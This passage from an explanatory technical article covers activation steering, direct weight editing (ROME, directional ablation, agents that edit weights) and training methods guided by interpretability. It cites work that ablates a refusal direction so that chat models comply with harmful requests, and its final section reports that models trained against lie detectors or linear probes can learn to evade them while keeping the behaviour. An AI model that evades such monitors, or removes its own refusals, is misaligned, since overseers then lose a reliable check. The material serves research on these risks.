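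In 2024, Anthropic tested whether feature steering could reduce social biases in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Sprejer and colleagues' summary, the steering had unpredictable effects on things other than the target. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tests for such effects systematically. Researchers steer one safety behaviour, such as refusal, and measure what happens to others across nine areas. The paper calls such links between behaviours entanglement. A developer who steers towards an apparently harmless trait, such as enthusiasm, needs to run the same safety tests, because that edit can also affect safety.

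Yang and colleagues found that some weak edits improved Gemma-2-2B's MMLU scores, but the gains disappeared or became losses when they reversed the directions. This is evidence that the content of a direction matters, because reversing it would have made little difference if any small disturbance helped.

They also ranked the methods separately on each side effect, and the rankings often disagreed. On the larger model, the clearest case was refusal of harmless requests, whose ranking correlated weakly or negatively with those for most other side effects. A method that preserves fluency and mathematical ability may still make the model refuse too many harmless requests, so refusals have to be tested separately.

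Adding the fear direction to Zhou's building inspector increased the average damage severity in the model's written reports, as one would expect. But subtracting it also increased the reported severity, and it made the final ratings so lenient that the model called no building unsafe. An engineer who read only the reports would have misjudged how the edit affected the ratings.

Conditional steering exposes fewer requests to these side effects. If steering lowers accuracy by 20 points but the condition wrongly triggers on 2% of ordinary requests, average accuracy on those ordinary requests falls by only 0.4 points. The side effects still apply in full to requests that rightly trigger the edit.

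Adjusting the strength at each token, a finer version of the same idea, gives mixed results. On Gemma-2-9B, Heyman and Vandeputte's method, applied in a single layer, raised the concept score by 1.22 and lowered relevance by 0.33, while ReFT-r1, a trained direction, raised the concept score by 1.24 and lowered relevance by 0.91. On Gemma-2-2B, their method raised the concept score slightly more than ReFT-r1 did (0.78 compared with 0.68) but lowered relevance nearly twice as much (0.59 compared with 0.32). Its advantage over ReFT-r1 may therefore depend on the model.

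### More hits without better judgement

Steering can improve a detector's headline score without making it any better at telling cases apart. Suppose a model gives each building a danger score. The scores of safe buildings follow a normal distribution around 0, those of unsafe buildings follow one around 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model calls a building unsafe if its score exceeds a threshold. With 100 buildings of each kind:

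| Threshold | Unsafe buildings flagged | Safe buildings flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31 | 7 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 69% |

The lower threshold catches more than twice as many unsafe buildings and raises accuracy, but the scores are exactly the same. Signal detection theory separates the two aspects with a pair of formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

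$H$ is the share of unsafe buildings flagged, $F$ is the share of safe buildings flagged, and $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the model separates the two groups, and the criterion $c$ measures its bias against flagging buildings. In the example, $d'$ stays at 1 while $c$ falls from 1 to 0.

Zhou's fear direction had a similar effect. It raised the number of unsafe buildings flagged from 10 to 28 of the 37, but it also raised false alarms among the other 28 buildings from 0 to 10. The criterion fell from 1.35 to −0.16, and the sensitivity fell from 1.52 to 1.03.

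The fall in sensitivity is much less certain than the fall in the criterion. The unsteered model raised no false alarms, which would make $d'$ infinite, so Zhou adds half a case to each count and one case to each total. If that model had raised one false alarm, its corrected $d'$ would also have been about 1.03, and there would have been no apparent loss. The data support the claim that steering didn't improve discrimination, but they don't firmly establish that it made discrimination worse.

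An obvious alternative to steering is to lower the threshold on the model's output probabilities, which needs no access to activations. When Zhou set the threshold so that the model again flagged 38 buildings, $d'$ was 0.53, compared with 1.03 under steering. His figures work out to 25 correct flags and 13 false alarms for the threshold, compared with 28 and 10 for steering. Zhou considers this a practical reason to steer, but a difference of three buildings is too small to settle which method is better.

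Whether the new criterion is useful depends on how common unsafe buildings are. They make up 57% of Zhou's test set. In a district where they make up 5%, at the same rates, steering would find 24 more of the 50 unsafe buildings in every thousand and wrongly flag about 340 of the other 950. That might be acceptable for choosing which buildings to inspect again, but not for ordering evacuations.

### Minimum tests before release

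These tests depend on the hook working. A developer should set the limits for acceptable losses before seeing any results, and should also run every test on the unsteered model.

1. **Compare with simpler options.** Test a good prompt and a random direction of matched impact on the same inputs. If fine-tuning is a realistic alternative, include it.
2. **Count failures and reversals.** Report the share of inputs on which the edit has no effect and the share on which it has the opposite effect. Include other languages and phrasings that users are likely to use.
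3. **Sweep the strength.** Start at zero and continue until the text breaks. Choose a strength on one set of inputs and confirm it on another.
4. **Rebuild the edit from different examples.** If the results change much, collect more examples before continuing.
5. **Read long answers.** Score relevance and fluency separately, and include conversations as long as real ones.
6. **Test general ability with written reasoning.** Count wrong and missing answers separately, and use enough questions to detect the largest acceptable loss.
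7. **Test safety whatever the target.** Measure help with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, social bias and truthfulness. Report each result on its own, because an average can hide a serious failure.
8. **For yes-or-no decisions, report hits and false alarms.** Calculate $d'$ and $c$, repeat the calculation for the expected share of positive cases, and check whether moving the output threshold would do the same job.

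## Editing the weights directly

A steering edit that passes these tests still needs a hook in every run, and hooks are awkward to use in the engines that companies use to serve models. Some activation edits have an exact equivalent in the weights, so a developer can write them into the model file once and remove the hook.

### Making a steering edit permanent

Adding a constant vector at every token is the easiest edit to make in the weights, since a developer can add the vector to the bias of an MLP's last linear layer. Llama models have no bias there, so the developer has to create one and check that the serving software reads it.

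A developer can also convert edits to single neurons into weight edits. With vectors written as columns, a neuron contributes its value times one column of $W$, so doubling the column doubles the contribution. To hold the neuron's value at 5, the developer sets its column to zero and adds five times the old column to the bias. The edit that made Llama continue "The truth is the" with "lie" could become permanent this way.

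Removing a direction $v$ of length 1 takes more work, because any layer could write it back. The developer has to replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$W' = (I - vv^\top)\,W$$

Multiplying by $v^\top$ gives $v^\top W' = v^\top W - v^\top W = 0$, so the new matrix never writes anything along $v$, whatever its input. With $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.48 \\ -0.6 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

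The first column changes from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), just as a hook would change an activation of (2, 1). The token embeddings, attention output matrices, MLP output matrices and any biases all need the same edit. The stream is then a sum of vectors with no component along $v$. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this edit to stop open chat models from refusing harmful requests. To hold the component at 5 instead of 0, a developer can remove the direction everywhere and then add $5v$ to every token's embedding.

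Other activation edits have no equivalent weight edit. The weights are the same for every token, so changing them can't reproduce an edit that starts only after the prompt or after the model's opening words. Conditional steering and activation capping compare a value to a threshold, which a matrix can't do. An engineer could add neurons that make the comparison, but that changes the network's design.

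Edits to the stream at a single layer are a less obvious exception. Suppose a hook removes $v$ after layer 16 only. Most of the stream at that point comes from earlier layers and bypasses the matrices of layer 16. Changing those matrices would leave the earlier contributions in place, and changing the matrices of earlier layers would alter what the first 16 layers compute. LoReFT has the same problem unless it edits the output of one module before it is added to the stream.

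A related method finds the change by training. The post *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracting one copy's weight changes from the other's. Adding a multiple of the difference to the original weights changes traits such as sycophancy. According to the post, the effect often generalises further than activation steering.

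### Rewriting one fact

The best-known method for editing weights directly is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It is meant to change one fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, without changing any others.

ROME treats the output matrix $W$ of one MLP as a lookup table. The neuron values at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" are the key $k$, and the vector $Wk$ that the MLP adds to the stream is the entry under that key. To move the tower to Rome, the program does the following:

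1. It runs the model on several short texts that contain the subject and averages the neuron values at the subject's last token. This gives $k$.
2. It searches for a vector $u$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. This search uses gradients, but it changes only $u$ and none of the weights.
3. It changes $W$ so that $k$ produces $u$, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

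The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(u - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, so it records which neurons are usually active and which are active together. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

Suppose there are two neurons, $W$ is the identity matrix, and the key is $k = (1, 1)$. The table now returns (1, 1) and should return (1, 3.5). In ordinary text the squared value of the first neuron averages 1 and that of the second averages 4, with no correlation between them. Then $C^{-1}k = (1, 0.25)$, the denominator is 1.25, and

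$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 1) now returns (1, 3.5), as required. But the edit also changes the output for the key (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (0, 1.5), and the output for (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Without $C$, both outputs would have changed by 1.25. Including $C$ shifts the disturbance from the neuron that ordinary text uses heavily to the one it uses less, but the outputs for most keys that resemble the edited one still change.

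### What the edited model gets wrong

ROME does well on direct questions about the edited fact, including rephrased ones, but has trouble with questions whose answers depend on that fact. A model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, and should mention it when asked about towers in Rome. A question about towers in Rome doesn't contain "Eiffel Tower", so nothing in it produces the edited key. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the weight edits they tested.

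Damage also accumulates over successive edits. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that repeatedly edited models slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, then collapsed abruptly. One possible reason, from the formula, is that each update slightly changes the outputs for other keys, and $C$ does not specifically account for facts edited earlier.

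Later methods are designed to limit this damage. MEMIT, from the developers of ROME, calculates thousands of edits together and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit (2024) restricts each update to directions in which the keys of preserved facts have almost no component. But even single edits look less reliable under realistic tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports a success rate of 38.5% in ordinary question answering, compared with about 96% in earlier work. Many earlier tests had fed the model the correct answer token by token while scoring it, so a wrong token couldn't affect the ones after it.

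ROME's choice of layer came from activation patching, which pointed to MLPs in the middle of the network. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by comparing where patching located each fact with how well an edit worked at each layer. Knowing the layer being edited predicted success well, and adding the patching result barely improved the prediction. The best layer to edit can differ from the one patching identifies because patching shows where restoring an activation brings back the old answer, while an edit needs a place where a new vector can override that answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, there can be many such places.

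### Another model chooses the edit

ROME's formula needs a person to supply the fact. In a November 2026 post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT instead asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to find the fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model with about 800 million weights. Astra could inspect the weights in Python and run the original and edited models on 50 rounds of practice problems, but it could not train Qwen or use gradients.

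Qwen's answers kept repeating the same reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to one direction, $v$, written by the MLPs of layers 15 and 19. It subtracted that direction from 64 columns of each MLP's output matrix, $W$, which resembles a partial version of $(I - vv^\top)W$. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33.1%.

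The edit didn't teach Qwen any mathematics. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), a preprint that repeats the experiment, reports that every MATH-500 answer the unedited model finished was correct, so its score of 6.7% was the share of answers it finished. Those problems were presumably easier than average, since edited models finished more answers but got only 77% to 85% of the finished ones right.

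Kundu used Claude Opus 5.5 in place of Astra, with 10, 25 or 50 rounds of 64 practice problems. The instructions didn't mention repetition. In the table below, GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Answers at limit | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (MIT) | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% | – |
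| Astra, 50 rounds | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% | 131,072 |
| Unedited (Kundu) | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% | – |
| Claude, 10 rounds | 51.4% | 67.4% | 48.9% | 39.1% | 18,519,147 |
| Claude, 25 rounds | 55.2% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 8,192 |
| Claude, 50 rounds | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% | 6,144 |
| Final norm × 0.6 only | 22.1% | 42.7% | 45.8% | 76.9% | 1,024 |
| Final norm × 0.68 only | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 79.0% | 1,024 |

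Claude's edit acts at the other end of the network. It has two parts. The first multiplies the model's final rescaling step, the norm, by 0.6 or 0.68, which multiplies every logit by the same factor $s$. Software that samples text divides the logits $z$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s z}{T}\right) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z}{T/s}\right)$$

With $T = 0.6$ and $s = 0.6$, this is the unedited model at temperature 1.0, except that the penalty for reusing tokens also becomes stronger by the same factor. The second part makes Qwen less likely to write "Wait", the word it kept using to reopen its reasoning, and more likely to write the marker that ends the reasoning.

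Kundu ran the first part alone as a control. It accounts for about a third of the gain on MATH-500, half on GSM8K and nearly all on IFEval, and it requires no access to the weights. In an earlier check with one answer per problem, the unedited model scored 19.6% at temperature 1.0. With the model's optional thinking mode off, none of 256 answers to four easy prompts reached the limit. That check was too small to show the effect on MATH-500 accuracy, but it suggests that the fault is partly a bad choice of settings. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a preliminary preprint from the Alan Turing Institute, likewise point to an analysis in which the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

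The number of weights changed is a poor measure of how drastic an edit is. In the run with 10 rounds, a software fault prevented Claude from saving changes to the embedding table, so it instead weakened the "Wait" signal in the output matrices of the last four layers. This altered 18.5 million weights but had a similar effect to altering 6,144.

Hase and colleagues' warning applies here too. Astra fixed the fault in layers 15 and 19, but Claude fixed it at the output, so Astra's success doesn't prove that the fault was in those layers. Claude considered removing an internal direction but decided that the one it could measure mixed repetition with ordinary reasoning. The results are a poor basis for ranking the two models, because Claude had summaries of Qwen's activations that Astra may not have had, and each budget had only one run.

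Astra's successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Claude's cheapest Qwen run took 1.8 hours and cost $1.80 in API charges, plus GPU time. The three benchmarks don't measure most of the side effects that matter for steering, such as changes in truthfulness or refusal.

### Adding an ability

Both studies included Google's Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely got stuck. Its MATH-500 score started at 6.8% in Astra's study and was between 6.8% and 7.7% after the edits. Claude's edit lowered the score from 9.2% to 8.3%, which is within sampling error. The Russian news article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from one local problem that an edit could remove.

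Language models can add a behaviour to a much smaller network if they can write the behaviour down as rules. Takehi and colleagues had Astra repair a network that drove a simulated car and always stalled on a ramp. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. In a similar experiment, Kundu had Claude repair two networks, one that had to rock a car up a hill and one that had to land a spacecraft. The best edits raised success from 0% to 100% on the hill task and from 0% to 85.6% on the landing task. But all ten of Claude's repairs inserted a textbook controller, and nine of them disconnected the units that training had produced.

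Networks written from nothing work the same way. Astra's network for the game Breakout has 20,486 weights, and only 815 of them are not zero. Goworek and colleagues had two language models translate it into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They then tried a task for which nobody has good rules, recognising handwritten digits, and Astra had to write the network without seeing any images:

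| Digit classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Astra's written networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| A trained network of the same design | 96.7% |

Getting half the digits right is far better than the 10% expected from guessing, so Astra did turn a rough idea of what digits look like into weights. Using the averages of real images still worked much better. Networks trained on data pick up many regularities that a person, or apparently a language model, can't state in advance.

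### Does a script do as well?

Many faults have a mechanical cause that an ordinary program could undo. In the preprint *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore compared an agent with scripts. They damaged vision models for classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and object detection in ways that can happen when someone moves a model to a new system. Some images arrived with inverted colours, some filters were stored back to front, and some detectors gave box coordinates in the wrong order.

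The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, could read the weights and run the model up to 50 times, but couldn't use gradients. After the first round, the researchers no longer told it whether a fault existed. They scored each edit by the share of the lost performance that it restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{edited}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}{s_{\text{sound}} - s_{\text{faulty}}}$$

An edit counted as a repair if it restored at least 80% of the score lost to the fault. For instance, if a fault lowered a score from 78 to 40, the edit had to raise it to at least 70.4. Over 183 runs, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 sound ones.

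One repair shows how much the weights can give away. The researchers had added 6 to a detector's score for "background", which made it overlook objects. In a classifier with a softmax output, the gradient for the bias $\beta_k$ of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is the right class. These gradients add up to zero over all classes, so standard training leaves the sum of the biases where it started, close to zero. Two of the three agents noticed that the sum was 6.03, found the excess in the background entry and subtracted it. They needed no labelled images.

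After the main rounds, Li and colleagues wrote the best script they could, using what they had learned from the faults and from the agent's own solutions. The script locates suspicious layers, tries a list of corrections and keeps any that clearly raise the score. Of the 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, the script repaired 30 and the agent repaired 33. Neither edited any of the six sound models in that comparison. This shows that an agent isn't necessary once the kinds of fault are known, but not that an engineer could have written the script without that knowledge.

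The researchers then deliberately invented five kinds of fault that the script didn't cover, such as reversing the sign of a filter or swapping pairs of classes. The agent repaired all 15 models, typically after running the model four times, while the unchanged script repaired 4. Adding five entries to the script's list would fix that gap, but the agent didn't need anyone to write those entries first.

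The agent found it harder to diagnose a fault than to repair it. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where its diagnosis was correct, and in none where the diagnosis was wrong. Many of the correct diagnoses relied on statistics that some vision models store about their normal activations. Vision Transformers don't store these statistics, and the agent repaired 4 of 12 faulty ones without them and 8 of 12 when the researchers supplied them. The agent also struggled to restore the order of 256 shuffled channels, and it tended to stop after finding the larger of two faults.

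Fan and colleagues (2026) had language models repair a weight matrix in which some rows had been overwritten with noise. Li and colleagues found that, in their vision models, a script that sets unusually large rows to zero recovers 94 to 100% of the performance lost to such noise. Because they used different models, this doesn't show that the script would have worked in Fan's case, but someone should test it there.

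### When fine-tuning is enough

Li and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, but they used only 200 to 500 labelled images, which makes this a poor test of the method. Fine-tuning recovered a good part of the segmentation model's lost performance, but it lowered the accuracy of intact classifiers by 1.9 to 13 percentage points.

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), a preprint, tested direct weight editing under more favourable conditions. It used small networks that decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. A request needs a physicist if it meets any of four conditions, such as asking for a tumour dose above its own upper limit. The researchers trained 18 networks with planted flaws. For some networks, one condition appeared in the training data only together with another, so the network could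 ignore the first condition and still get every training case right.

Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights without any tools, identified the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks, and repaired all 16, typically by changing only three parameters. Fine-tuning on 200,000 labelled requests repaired every network in seconds, but changed nearly every parameter. The fine-tuning data included the cases missing from the flawed training, so it in effect supplied the location of the problem. Here the labels could be generated automatically, because the rules are simple enough to write as code.

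Most of these networks have 433 parameters, and a physicist can review three changed numbers much more easily than 433. But even a small edit can fail. Some edits that used large values failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding can erase a small difference between two large values. Anyone who edits weights should test the model in the number format in which it will run.

The language model was also less careful with healthy networks than the agent in the vision study, clearing only two of five without being pressed for an answer. Running each network on test requests and comparing its decisions with the coded rules exposed every flaw, so reading the weights wasn't necessary to detect a problem.

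A direct edit suits a fault that blocks an ability the model already has, such as Qwen's failure to stop. It can also insert a rule that the editor knows how to write. If the ability exists only as patterns in examples, the model needs training. If someone can name the likely faults, a script costs less to run than an agent and gives the same result every time. If the original model is still available, comparing it with the converted copy will locate most conversion errors. Fine-tuning is enough when plenty of correct labels cover the failing cases. An agent is worth trying when nobody knows the cause and a separate test set can show whether its repair worked. When a fact has changed since training, adding a sentence to the prompt is usually still the simplest fix.

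## Using internal readings to guide training

Fine-tuning teaches a model whatever the training examples have in common, including unintended habits. A developer with access to the model's activations can use them to choose training examples, alter what the model computes during training, or calculate the reward.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat these as different ways of taking an unwanted part out of the reward. Training usually maximises a reward $r$ while penalising the model for moving far from its original behaviour $\pi_0$. The ideal result is

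$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the model is equally likely to give a plain answer or a flattering one. Both are correct, but raters like flattery, so the plain answer earns 1 and the flattering one earns 2. Training then makes the flattering answer $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the plain one. If a probe gives the flattery a score of 1, the developer can subtract that score from the reward, and the two answers stay equally likely.

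### Choosing the examples

Preference training, usually by a method called DPO (direct preference optimisation), uses prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. It makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, use activations to find the pairs that taught a model something bad:

1. Collect prompts on which the model behaves badly after DPO but not before. Run both answers through the earlier model, average the activations over each answer's tokens, and subtract the good answer's average from the bad one's. The mean over 150 prompts gives a direction for the behaviour.
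2. For every training pair, subtract the rejected answer's average activation from the preferred answer's.
3. Rank the pairs by their cosine similarity with the direction.
4. Remove the top pairs, or swap their labels, and repeat the training.

They applied this to OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose 378,341 training pairs are public. DPO had taught the model to comply with some harmful requests when they were followed by a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Removing 30,000 pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers from 7–8% to 2.9%, and swapping their labels instead lowered it to 1.7%. Ranking all the pairs cost $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge.

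Researchers outside Goodfire, where Aranguri works, have tried the method on another fault. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Columbia studied how often OLMo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when the user objects. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, and removing up to 60,000 of the about 260,000 preference pairs had little effect on it.

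The reason appears to be that every pair contributes a little. In nearly half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in at a rate of 35%, while swapping all their labels produced a rate of 0.6%. Yet only 11 pairs in the data set involve a user correcting a fact, and in those the preferred answer never gives in. Filtering suits a fault that comes from a limited number of bad examples, so here it would make more sense to change which models write the answers.

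### Steering during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a different use of directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on answers that show a trait, such as malice, and on answers that don't. Their method adds this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A small example shows why adding the unwanted trait can work, though it seems counterintuitive.

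Suppose the training examples fit best when the component along the "evil" direction is 5, and the model's own component is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's own component to 5. If the software adds 4 along that direction during training, the total is 5, and changing the model's own component would not improve the fit. If it adds 6, the total is 7, so training lowers the model's own component to −1. When the software stops adding the vector, the component is −1, which is lower than it was before training.

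Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured something similar in Qwen2.5-7B. On malicious training data, the gradient initially pushed activations towards the evil direction, and adding the vector reversed the push. After training, the activations' component along the evil direction was 7.0 below the original model's with this defence and 5.7 above it without. The model's evil score, from 0 to 100, was 33.3 with the defence and 91.7 without.

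*Inoculation prompting* puts a request for the bad trait in front of each training example and leaves it out later. It did about as well as the vector, with a score of 31.6. The vector had a clear advantage only when the model was already malicious before this training. In that case, the vector lowered the score by 61.0 points compared with undefended training, while the prompts lowered it by 0.7.

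Both defences also blocked some harmless learning. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious examples in capital letters, undefended training made 99.4% of the output uppercase, compared with 50.8% with the vector and 54.8% with the prompts. The vector reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

In the best outside test, *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bonn fine-tuned the same Qwen model on four sets of subtly harmful answers, which normally make a model misbehave on unrelated questions too. Steering with an evil vector during training reduced this wider misbehaviour by an average of 96.6%. But steering hurt reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, while weak steering left it at 66% and strong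 steering lowered it to 38%. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and the vector makes those attempts worse.

Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by adding 5% safe examples to the training data. They chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than a normal model did. The method reduced the misbehaviour by 94.3%, and it requires only answer probabilities, not activations.

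Steering away from the trait during training can backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which this steering raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. The increase fits the small example, where subtracting 4 leaves a total of −3, so the model's own component has to rise to 9 to fit the data. The experiment used one 7-billion-weight model and one run per condition.

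### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes a direction instead of adding to it. It uses the same projection as steering, but only during training. The projection holds the component at zero, so later layers can't use the concept to fit the examples, and no gradient from those layers reaches the component. In the small example, training would not push the model's own component away from 1. The method can still fail if the concept is also represented in directions that the projection doesn't remove.

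The choice of concept matters. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, while blocking chosen features of a sparse autoencoder. Blocking features for artefacts in the data improved predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

Blocking only the weight update is not enough to prevent a trait. Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient along the evil direction but left the activations alone. The evil score was still 89.6, compared with 90.0 after normal training, because training produced the trait in other ways.

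### A probe's output as the reward

Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Checking the dozens of factual claims in a long answer is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of that checking with probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B:

1. The model answers a factual question at length.
2. One probe marks the claims in the answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
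3. When that probability is high, the program asks the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. A frozen copy of the original model reads the reply. A probe on the copy's activations estimates the probability that the reply deals with the error properly. The program multiplies this by scores for legibility and relevance.
5. Reinforcement learning uses the product as its reward and updates the model, but not the copy or the probes.

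Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but the trained weights account for only 10 percentage points of this. Another 35 come from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 come from the errors that the retractions and corrections resolve. To produce each one, the system writes 32 replies to the suspicious claim and uses the probes to choose among them. An untrained Gemma with the same monitor and inserted replies achieved a reduction of about 31%. The full benefit therefore requires probes on the running model, and the new weights alone would give only the 10% reduction.

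Calculating the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. This comparison apparently leaves out the cost of the labels for the probes.

The claim that performance on standard benchmarks didn't suffer is mostly right, but MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The other nine scores changed by one point or less. If the test used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the drop is probably not due to chance. The original Gemma also scored 23.3% in this test set-up on a mathematics benchmark where Google reports 83.8%, so the set-up might miss a loss of mathematical ability.

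All seven researchers work at Goodfire, and the paper is a preprint. Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so a consistent error by Gemini could affect both. The researchers audited samples by hand. Nobody outside Goodfire appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Silico

In April 2026, Goodfire released Silico, a product built around such methods. MIT Technology Review's *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs* (2026) describes it as a way to look inside a model and adjust its parameters during training. Silico's agent runs a research project, whereas the agents in the weight-editing studies changed a model without training it. The customer gives the agent a goal and access to a model and data. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the agent then plans experiments, runs them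 across several machines, monitors them and returns results that the customer can inspect. It can use probes, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis and data attribution.

According to The Cognitive Revolution, Silico began as an internal tool and costs companies $1,000 per user per month. Projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can cost millions.

The evidence for the agent itself is thin. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* reports that an earlier in-house agent, working on the genetic model Evo 2, found a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA. Human researchers had already found the same feature, so the result is easy to verify but provides little evidence of how the agent would perform on problems with unknown answers. An independent audit, announced in Goodfire's *SOC 2 Type II*, covered security. Blank and colleagues tested one kind of data attribution, and Kaczér and colleagues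 tested steering during training, but neither group tested an agent that decides when to use these methods. It is therefore unknown how often Silico reaches a correct diagnosis.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

Some AI safety researchers object to the whole approach. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against one's own interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The argument runs as follows:

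1. Training reinforces any change that improves the score, whether or not it changes the behaviour.
2. Some changes improve a detector's score and leave the behaviour as it was.
3. Such a change may be easier to learn than giving up the behaviour.
4. If it happens, the detector reports success, and developers lose a check they could have used on the finished model.

The first step is how training works. The invented lie detector from earlier illustrates the second step. It gave a score of 10 to a lie told in role-play, with activations (3, 1). If training changed the activations to (0, 1), the score would fall to 1, below the threshold of 5, but the second activation, which controls the lie, would not change.

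Whether a model learns to evade a detector or to change the behaviour it detects depends on the training method and the detector. Wehner and Fritz (2025) summarise two studies of this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion. Gupta and Jenner found that models learned to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, but not probes that use attention. Goodfire's hallucination probes use attention, so their success may not carry over to simpler probes.

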